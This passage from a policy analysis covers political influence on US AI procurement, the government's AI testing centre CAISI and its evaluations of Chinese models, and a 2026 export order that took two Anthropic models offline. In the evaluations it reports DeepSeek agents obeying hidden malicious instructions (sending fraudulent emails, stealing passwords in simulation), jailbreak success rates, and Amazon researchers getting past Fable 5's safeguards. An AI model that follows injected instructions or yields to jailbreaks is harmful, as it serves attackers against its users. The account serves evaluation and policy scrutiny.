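In *Politically Connected Boards of Directors and the Allocation of Procurement Contracts*, Goldman, Rocholl and So (2013) classified the directors of large US companies by their past political posts and studied the 1994 election, in which Republicans won control of both houses of Congress. Companies with Republican-connected boards became significantly more likely to see a large increase in contracts, and those with Democratic-connected boards a large decrease. A new majority may also want to buy different things, which could help some companies for reasons other than their connections, but the pattern remained when the researchers controlled for each company's industry and other characteristics.

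A cleaner comparison comes from Lithuania, which banned corporate donations to political parties in 2012. *Political Contributions and Public Procurement* (Baltrunaite, 2020) compares former donors with other bidders before and after the ban. The donors' chance of winning a tender fell by five percentage points relative to the others. For example, suppose donors won 30% of their bids before the ban and other firms won 20%. If donors won 24% afterwards and the others won 19%, the donors' lead would have shrunk from ten points to five. A general downturn would have affected both groups, so it can't easily explain the change. The comparison would be misleading if donors happened to become worse suppliers in the same year.

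Political connections can also help a company after it wins a contract. In *Political Influence and the Renegotiation of Government Contracts*, Brogaard, Denes and Duchin (2021) studied what happened when politicians' sudden deaths and resignations cut companies' connections at times the companies did not choose. They found that connected companies bid low, then renegotiated the amount, deadlines and incentives in their own favour. Counting only who won contracts would miss this, and the low bids could make connected companies look cheap.

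This finding is a reason to watch what happens when the 42-cent price ends in March 2027. By then, some agencies may have built Grok into their work and find it costly to leave. Agencies may be just as dependent on other AI companies that offered introductory prices, so any sign of favouritism would be in whether xAI gets better terms than those companies.

*Partisan Procurement* (Dahlström, Fazekas and Lewis, 2021) analysed US federal contracts from 2003 to 2015 to examine which agencies are most open to influence. Non-competitive contracts were most common in executive departments, particularly in the department-wide offices where political appointees have most control. Politicised agencies, but not others, gave more of these contracts to battleground states. They also changed suppliers more when the presidency passed to the other party. If supplier quality explained these patterns, they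 should not depend so much on how many appointees an agency has. However, the patterns could also arise because politicised offices buy different things or because a new president has new priorities.

*Agency Independence, Campaign Contributions, and Favoritism in US Federal Government Contracting* (Fazekas, Ferrali and Wachs, 2023) added donations to similar data and scored contracts for warning signs of favouritism, such as a lack of competition. Raising a company's donations from $10,000 to $5 million increased its score by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a modest effect for a 500-fold increase. In the agencies least insulated from politics, the same increase added a further third of a standard deviation. A high score indicates only a risk of favouritism, because an agency can have a good reason to buy without competition.

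These results make political influence on the Grok deals more plausible, especially because the White House gave instructions to the head of purchasing. But an average across thousands of contracts can't show whether politics influenced a particular one. The US data also end before agencies began to buy large language models, and the Pentagon's four awards in July 2025 are far too few for a statistical comparison.

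### The JEDI contract and the limits of investigation

An investigation of a single contract can use emails and testimony, which statistical studies leave out. The Pentagon's inspector general attempted one after Microsoft won the JEDI contract in October 2019. The contract, for cloud computing, was worth up to $10 billion over ten years, and Amazon had been the favourite to win it. Trump had often attacked Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, who owns the *Washington Post*. Three months before the award, Trump said publicly that he would look into complaints about the contract. A former Pentagon aide wrote that in 2018 Trump had told the defence secretary to "screw Amazon" out of the deal.

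In April 2020, the inspector general concluded that the Pentagon had followed procurement rules in the selection and that no one senior had pressed the evaluators to choose Microsoft. The inspector general also found that two officials had broken ethics rules. One had lied about his job talks with Amazon, and the other had worked on the project while owning Microsoft shares. The inspector general judged that neither violation affected the award.

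But the office could not determine what the White House had said to senior Pentagon officials, because the Pentagon's lawyers told witnesses not to answer questions about those conversations, citing the president's right to confidential advice. Investigators could clear the people who scored the bids, but not establish whether the president had tried to influence the officials above them. They also did not assess whether Microsoft's bid was better.

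The courts did not determine motive either. In February 2020 a judge halted work on the JEDI contract because Amazon was likely to show that the Pentagon had misjudged one of Microsoft's storage offers, a technical error that she could check against the written requirements. In April 2021 she allowed Amazon to pursue its claim of political interference. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI that July, saying its needs had changed, before the court decided the claim.

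The Pentagon's JEDI cloud contract left far more to examine than the Grok deals have. It had published requirements, written scores, and evaluators whose names the Pentagon kept confidential to protect them from pressure. A wealthy losing bidder was also willing to sue. In 2022 the Pentagon split its next big cloud contract among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and in 2025 it made four AI awards at once. Buying from several companies protects the military from dependence on one, but it also leaves no major bidder with a reason to challenge the selection in court. Outsiders examining the Grok deals have therefore had to rely on leaks, senators' letters and a news organisation's lawsuit.

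## The US government's AI testing centre

The US Commerce Department runs a small centre that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, often before their public release. It is part of NIST, the successor to the bureau that tested AD-X2. It is best known as CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, its name from June 2025 until autumn 2026. CAISI has published some of its evaluations in detail, so outsiders can judge how technical its work is. GSA did not publish Grok's scores in such detail. But CAISI lost two directors between April and July 2026, and by November it had stopped publishing.

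### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Commerce Department created the centre in November 2023, at President Biden's direction, as the AI Safety Institute. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced her departure in February 2025, shortly after Trump took office, while the institute's supporters feared layoffs. Fortune (2025) reported that NIST also had no permanent director at the time.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took "safety" out of the centre's name that June. He complained that earlier officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) quotes his statement: "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." Trump's AI Action Plan then gave the centre openly competitive tasks: comparing American AI with that of adversaries, tracking how widely people use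 foreign models, and looking for foreign influence in them. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* found in May 2026 that the centre had carried on testing, though many had expected it to give up safety work altogether.

In autumn 2026 the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". NIST also titled its general web page on AI *Super intelligence*.

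### What companies provide, and what the results can do

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements in 2024. By the time Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026, the Commerce Department had renegotiated the first two to match Lutnick's directions. Two months after the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a spokesperson told Axios that the company's agreement was still in force.

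Under the agreements, CAISI can test models before and after release and do research with their developers. Companies often provide versions with some or all safeguards removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testers need these versions because safeguards can hide a model's ability to explain, for example, how to attack a power station. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified facilities.

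CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) illustrates this access. It compared the Chinese model with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. To measure the American models' maximum capabilities, CAISI staff used versions without their usual external filters. These versions still had the refusal behaviour learned in training.

The agreements are voluntary, and a bad result has no legal force. CAISI cannot stop a launch or fine anyone, and NIST writes only of "voluntary product improvements". But CAISI's findings reach people who can act on them. The specialists from other agencies see results, and Ted Budd, a Republican senator, has praised CAISI's published work for helping businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms".

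### The DeepSeek evaluation

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published its evaluation of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anyone can download and run. It compared R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with Anthropic's Opus 4 and three OpenAI models: GPT-5, the cheaper GPT-5-mini, and gpt-oss, which is also free to download. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI had built privately with universities and other agencies.

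NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. It also reports that one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance.

The models differed most on security. CAISI hid malicious instructions in the material given to agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. Agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as those running on leading American models. They sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and stole passwords, all in a simulation. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

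In December 2025 CAISI listed the ability scores of most of these models together, while reporting on another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking. The figures are percentages of tasks solved:

| Benchmark | Subject | Best US model | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Cyber | 66.7 (Opus 4) | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench | Cyber | 73.5 (GPT-5) | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 66.7 (Opus 4) | 42.6 | 54.8 |
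| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge | 90.2 (Opus 4) | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU | Knowledge | 87.7 (GPT-5) | 77.7 | 82.2 |
| GPQA | Science | 86.9 (GPT-5) | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 91.8 (GPT-5) | 82.3 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 91.9 (GPT-5) | 72.9 | 77.6 |

Lutnick said in the press release that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The scores support a more modest claim, since the best American models were far ahead in cyber tasks but barely ahead in general knowledge. V3.1 beat gpt-oss, the only American model in the comparison that a business could download and run itself, on six of the eight benchmarks. A business that wanted such a model therefore had a reason to consider DeepSeek, if it could deal with the security problems.

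NIST's press release also makes one gap sound bigger than it was. It states that the best American model solved "over 20% more tasks" in software engineering and cyber. In software engineering, the scores were 66.7% and 54.8%, a gap of about 12 percentage points.

### Scoring agreement with Chinese government narratives

CAISI also asked the models politically sensitive questions and checked the answers for claims that the Chinese Communist Party promotes. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" party narratives as the American models did.

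In its report on Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI defined the measure as the average percentage of the party's talking points that a model's answers agree with. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and close to zero in Spanish and Arabic. The choice of languages therefore strongly affects the result. A test with equal numbers of Chinese and English questions would give Kimi about 16.5%, more than twice its English score. CAISI had also added questions since the DeepSeek report, and warned readers not to compare the two sets of scores.

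This test measures the system and can reveal a real defect. If a model denies a documented event because a government censors it, a researcher or journalist who uses the model gets a false answer. But somebody had to decide which claims to list and which of those were misleading. That is easy when a claim denies a massacre and much harder when it concerns who ought to govern Taiwan. CAISI also looked for only one government's narratives, so a model that repeated another government's propaganda would have lost no points.

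"Four times as many" is hard to interpret without the underlying rates. It could mean 4% against 1% or 80% against 20%, and a buyer would react very differently to the two.

The Trump administration made a political choice, stated openly in its Action Plan, to test Chinese models for Chinese propaganda. An elected government is entitled to worry about a rival's influence. The scores for hacking, coding and resistance to attack are technical findings, because another laboratory could run the public tests and check the results. The narrative score is partly technical and partly political, because a laboratory repeating the count would first have to accept CAISI's list of narratives. Lutnick's claim about foreign AI in general was a political conclusion that tests of three models from one company could not establish.

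CAISI's later reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 did not include the narrative test.

### Better methods and less convenient results

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. It had committed itself to a set of benchmarks in advance, so nobody could drop the ones that turned out badly. Staff then combined the scores with a method from exam design, which treats each model as a student and each task as a question. The chance that a model solves a task depends on the model's ability, θ, and the task's difficulty, δ:

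p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI converted the abilities into points, on a scale where every extra 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would therefore succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier, so CAISI put China's lag at eight months.

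DeepSeek's own report had suggested a lag of about two months. The difference came largely from the choice of tests, including some that no developer could have prepared for. On a well-known public benchmark for fixing software, V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private programming test written by CAISI, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. DeepSeek may have trained its model with the public test in mind, or PortBench may measure a skill that V4 Pro lacks. Outsiders cannot find out which, because PortBench is kept secret to prevent cheating and they cannot run it themselves.

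The eight-month estimate also depends on CAISI's decision to weight its five subjects equally. V4 Pro nearly matched the American models in mathematics but trailed badly in abstract reasoning, so giving mathematics more weight would shrink the lag.

Other results fit poorly with claims of American dominance. V4 Pro cost less to use than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks, whereas in 2025 CAISI had found DeepSeek more expensive. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed like an American model from December 2025, a lag of about six months. It also resisted every publicly known hijacking attack that CAISI tried. CAISI would have had little reason to publish these findings if it simply wrote what its political superiors wanted.

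CAISI disclosed a remaining weakness in its comparison of safeguards. Its staff ran a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 on their own servers, but tested the American models' safeguards with the companies' filters switched on. This comparison is fair for a business that plans to run GLM-5.2 itself. Someone who uses the model through Z.ai's service might see different results. CAISI's choice of attacks has become fairer since 2025. It tried 30 jailbreaks on each model and used the one that worked best, rather than reporting one common jailbreak, so a developer could not score well merely by blocking a famous one.

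These evaluations do better on the four questions than most of the government decisions about AI companies in 2025 and 2026. CAISI published much of its method, measured the models directly and ran the same ability tests on Chinese and American ones. It offers no formal way to contest a result, but critics can partly check its findings by repeating the public tests on a downloadable model, and CAISI reported the developers' own claims next to its findings.

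### Collin Burns and Chris Fall

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI, but dropped him within days. According to MeriTalk's summary of a Washington Post report, officials asked him to resign after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic. Mitchell's unnamed sources said that Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department picked Chris Fall instead. A department official thanked Burns and said it had decided to move in a different direction.

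The two accounts disagree about whether Burns had started. The department gave no reason, so its account does not contradict the Post's explanation, which is plausible because Anthropic was fighting the government in two courts at the time. But it is odd that the White House noticed so late, since Burns's LinkedIn profile listed Anthropic as his employer from December 2024.

There is a reasonable case for rejecting Burns, because he would have supervised tests of models from his former employer and its competitors, and a competitor might have doubted his fairness. But governments usually handle such conflicts by requiring officials to sell shares and stay out of certain decisions. If recent work for an AI company disqualifies candidates, the department could have said so before choosing one. Such a rule would also exclude many of the people who know how to test these models.

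Chris Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. He was a qualified scientist with government experience, so the episode did not put a party loyalist without expertise in charge of testing. Fall signed up the three new companies in May. In June, after the export order against Anthropic, he held technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick discussed access to advanced models abroad.

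Fall resigned in July, three months after he started. A Commerce official told Axios that his appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. In April the department's spokesman had called Fall "the next Director" and mentioned no time limit. Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean who had become director of NIST on 30 June, took over as the centre's acting head. In November the centre still had no permanent director.

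Like Astin in 1953, CAISI's directors had no protection against dismissal. No staff threatened to leave on Burns's behalf, and he had no published work at the centre for scientists to defend.

### The halt to published evaluations

On 9 June 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing assessments until the government had carried out Trump's new executive order on AI security, according to the summary in The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations*. The order assigned the Treasury and two security agencies to set up classified cyber tests.

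The Standing writes that CAISI had published more than 40 evaluations. NIST had said only that CAISI had completed that many, and some of the models were still secret. The public had probably never seen most of the results, so the halt ended a small but valuable supply of information.

The halt was also incomplete at first. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July, a month after the Journal's story, and even includes a share valuation from 17 July. Officials may have made an exception for Chinese models or allowed work already under way to finish.

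Secrecy is sometimes justified. A detailed account of how an unreleased model breaks into computer networks could help criminals, and companies would share less if CAISI published their trade secrets. These reasons apply less to a model that anyone can already download. Even where they do apply, CAISI could publish the overall score without describing the attack that produced it.

An exception for Chinese models would be a problem even if every report were accurate. In its published reports on DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM, CAISI looks for weaknesses in the Chinese models and uses American ones for comparison. If the public sees only these reports, it learns little about the faults of the models most Americans use.

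Senator Budd wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June. He supported the administration's work on cybersecurity but asked it to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd belongs to Trump's party and praised CAISI for exposing the flaws of Chinese models, so his objection is hard to dismiss as partisan. Members of Congress asked more questions in August.

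Some of the centre's work still reaches the public through a company. In October Scale AI, which builds tests for governments and businesses, published a benchmark it had developed with CAISSI on a subject the government chose. It consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful purposes. Scale tested about 30 models and announced that they usually answered even when they recognised the risk, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale hopes to build more such tests for the government, so it has a commercial interest in how people receive its work.

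### Answering to the White House

Two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, which ABC News published on 8 November as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), does not name the office. Both officials spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

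Supporters of closer ties expect them to bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. The White House makes the important decisions about AI, and a testing centre three levels down in the Commerce Department can easily be ignored. In June the administration gave the classified cyber tests to other agencies, so CAISI had already lost work by keeping its distance. Officials who must decide quickly whether a model is dangerous also need to talk to the people who tested it.

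Critics fear that officials could change or tone down findings to please the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, wants "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to do this work. No one has produced evidence that the White House altered a score, but it had already stopped the centre from publishing, which makes any alteration harder to detect. In 2025 anyone could compare Lutnick's claim of American dominance with CAISI's numbers, but outsiders can't correct similar claims about unpublished results.

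The White House is also less stable than supporters of close ties with it assume. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI policy, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. Two of Trump's main AI advisers had left or were about to leave. A testing centre that ties itself to one official may lose its influence when that official loses theirs.

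The Associated Press's sources did not say whether the White House wanted staff to "report" by briefing it at the same time as the company, or by getting its approval before finishing a finding. Simultaneous briefings would give officials the staff's expertise without control over the result. If staff needed approval, readers could no longer assume that a finding reflected only the tests.

### Budget and legal basis

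CAISI receives up to $10 million a year. That is about one-eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, which therefore has roughly $80 million to do similar work in a country with far fewer leading AI companies. The two bodies have run tests together. With so little money, CAISI depends more on companies for access, on other agencies for specialists and on partners such as Scale for tests. Its closeness to the White House had not visibly changed this by November, and Congress sets its budget.

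The centre also has no statute of its own. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes it as a body Lutnick created within his department, so he or a successor could presumably reorganise or close it.

A bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, would establish the centre by law under a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte considered the amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, more than the British budget, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker page, *AI Security and Innovation Act of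 2026*, lists that vote as the latest action.

The bill would keep the centre focused mainly on testing. For five years, other agencies could not use it to create new forms of enforcement, according to PolicyRisk. A broader House draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would go further and have the centre license outside auditors for AI companies. It would give the centre $300 million over three years, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The draft has met more resistance, partly because it would override many state AI laws. In the Senate, a third bill would also create the centre by law, keep its standards voluntary and require audits by the GAO and an inspector general.

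Even after authorising money, Congress has to vote separately each year to provide it. A statute would make it harder for a Commerce Secretary to abolish the centre, but the director would remain easy to dismiss unless Congress also limited the grounds for removal.

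## The export order that took two Anthropic models offline

CAISI's test results have no legal force, but another branch of the Commerce Department can restrict who receives American technology. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used that power to bar foreigners from two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 stayed off for 18 days.

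### From launch to shutdown

In April Anthropic held back an earlier Mythos model because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave it only to selected organisations, through a programme named Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own systems. On 9 June it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners with fewer.

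That week researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the bypass, but added that the cyber abilities of all the leading models worried him. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

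The two sides disagree about what happened on 12 June. Officials say they spent hours asking Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. A person close to Anthropic says the company first heard of a national security threat at 1 p.m., when the government phoned, gave no details and allowed 90 minutes to take both models down. Lutnick's letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic had taken both models offline by about 10 p.m.

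### How an is-informed letter works

Lutnick had sent an is-informed letter, which the department uses to tell one company privately that it needs an export licence. The requirement applies at once, without the public notice and comment that usually precede a general rule. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Broader public restrictions often follow, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Lutnick's letter was much broader than those earlier letters, covering every foreign national in the world.

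He cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

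An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the first power before (published in the Miami Herald as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that they understood section 4817 to require. They also asked for the facts behind the military-intelligence finding (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

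The second ground covers much less than the order did. Section 744.22 deals with a short list of countries, whereas Lutnick's order applied to a Canadian lawyer as much as to a Chinese intelligence officer. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the fear of foreign intelligence services a factual basis, but it found no precedent for basing a worldwide licence requirement on that fear.

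### Treating a model as a controlled item

Export law covers "technology", which the statute defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item. A jet engine blueprint clearly qualifies. A model's weights, the numbers set during training, also fit the definition fairly well, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. The Biden administration wrote a rule to control weights, and the Trump administration dropped it in May 2025.

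But Lutnick named the models themselves in his letter and did not identify any controlled item they were necessary for. Mayer Brown believes this was the first time the department had treated an AI model, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

### Treating remote access as an export

People use Fable 5 by sending requests to Anthropic's computers, and they never receive the model's weights. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it had none.

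The order depended on the "deemed export" rule to cover foreigners inside the United States. If a company in San Francisco shows controlled source code to an Indian engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India. But the rule applies only to a "release" of technology or source code, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt releases neither.

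The essay considers the government's likely reply that a foreign laboratory could ask the model a huge number of questions and train a copy on the answers. This does happen, and Anthropic has complained about it. But the deemed export rule excludes finished programs even though engineers can, with great effort, work backwards from them to the source code.

The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the order, unlike the supply chain designation, had a plausible legal framework. An answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon may itself be controlled "technology", and the user receives that answer. This theory best fits a ban on dangerous answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the department would also have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop such answers.

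### A customer's lawsuit

No court ruled on any of this. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a company with staff in Canada that had built litigation software on Fable 5, sued the government in Washington. Legion argued that the order went beyond the 2018 Act and other statutes, and that the model and its answers were "informational materials", which a separate sanctions law protects from such bans. It asked the judge to cancel the order.

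Legion dropped the case once Anthropic had restored access to the model, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. As a result, the government avoided a ruling on whether it may do the same thing again.

### How serious the weakness was

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit one. On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them.

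Anthropic later published tests to support this. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic also said it had deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless. Someone could therefore get some of these requests past the filters without reaching the model's dangerous abilities, and the company says this is what happened.

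Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a large financial stake in the outcome, since it had recently filed to list its shares. But it also had outside support. Katie Moussouris, who heads the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the order. The administration, however, had the NSA review Amazon's findings before acting and judged the evidence sufficient, according to a Politico report summarised by Digital Today. Neither the NSA's review nor Amazon's report is public.

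Both sides could be right about the facts and still disagree, because they were using different standards. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) distinguishes two ways to decide when a model needs controlling. The first is to look at what it adds to the tools attackers already have. If Anthropic's tests are accurate, the bypass added almost nothing. The second is to look at what the model can do overall. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the best human experts, and only safeguards separate Fable 5 from Mythos 5. An official might reasonably see one small bypass as a warning of a worse one, and nobody can take back a dangerous ability once it has spread. But Hoefer points out that the second approach could justify controls on nearly every leading model.

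### Cyber risk or leverage

Amazon's role in raising the alarm favours the security explanation, because Amazon was one of Anthropic's largest investors and had an obvious financial reason to keep the problem quiet. Officials were also worried before Jassy called. The administration had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked, but the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

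*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that officials also suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. The claim comes from one unnamed person familiar with the decision, and Anthropic says the White House never raised it in their talks about the bypass.

These earlier worries make a sudden pretext less likely but also make the 90-minute deadline harder to explain. Anthropic says it told the government about the launch several times and received explicit approval. If the NSA already considered the model too dangerous for foreigners to use, officials could have objected before hundreds of millions of people had access to it.

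Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Kessler said "is-informed" letters do not need their approval. He denied that the order was based on a phone call and said the government had evaluated the risk itself. When a member asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

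The lack of a review is weak evidence of motive, because the rules for such letters did not require a review, and the Treasury and the NSA were involved anyway. A review also might not have protected Anthropic, because one of the reviewers would have been the Defense Department. Its head, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to expel the company from the Pentagon.

The government's treatment of other companies is mixed evidence on whether politics drove the order. An administration official told Axios that no other model on the market reached the level of Mythos, and that any future model that did would have to go through the government. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and gave officials their names. OpenAI had much better relations with the White House, so Anthropic's politics cannot be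 the whole explanation. However, OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that refused, and it received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order after its own, with a threat of criminal penalties.

The best evidence that officials wanted leverage comes from their own remarks about matters other than what Fable 5 can do. "They screwed us," one official told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026), explaining that colleagues who had wanted to give Anthropic a chance now doubted it. Another source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that a change of attitude might be enough if no technical fix was possible. The administration was also annoyed that Anthropic had enlisted a cybersecurity expert whom it regarded as a "radical Democrat".

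David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, denied that the Pentagon dispute played any part, and a White House official called the two matters completely unrelated. No document contradicts them. Hegseth was pleased with the result, but that does not show he influenced it. Bessent, who took Amazon's call, was seen inside the administration as more reasonable about Anthropic.

From the evidence, the export order looks more like pressure to cooperate with a government scheme than revenge for the Pentagon contract. Officials complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" Trump's executive order of 2 June, which set up a voluntary scheme for showing new models to the government and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow that scheme. The administration probably did fear the model, but it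 also used an export power to make a company cooperate with a process that the President had called voluntary.

### What changed before the withdrawal

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to trusted partners on a list attached to his letter. These were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Anthropic could also give the model to their foreign employees and its own. Lutnick kept the ban on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day.

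By then Anthropic had made one technical change, training a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. If officials were worried about that technique, the filter was a good reason to relent.

Other facts make it doubtful that the filter was decisive. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong", yet Kessler had named CAISI when asked who assessed the risk. CAISI may have formed its view only after the order, but it has published nothing to settle this. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that an official said on 12 June that the model must stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defences. Lutnick did not mention those defences when he announced the withdrawal.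 He wrote of working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, a phrase that suits a licensing system.

The company also made promises, and Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three that Lutnick recorded in his letter of 30 June: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic separately offered officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for government tests. A government worried about hacking would want all of this. But promises about future models don't make Fable 5 safer, so the government gained more from the order than a repair.

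Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal. He addressed the letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, although the June 12 letter had gone to Amodei. Spencer Fane takes this as a sign that the two sides had bypassed Amodei in their negotiations, though the choice of addressee is weak evidence for that.

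### The four questions

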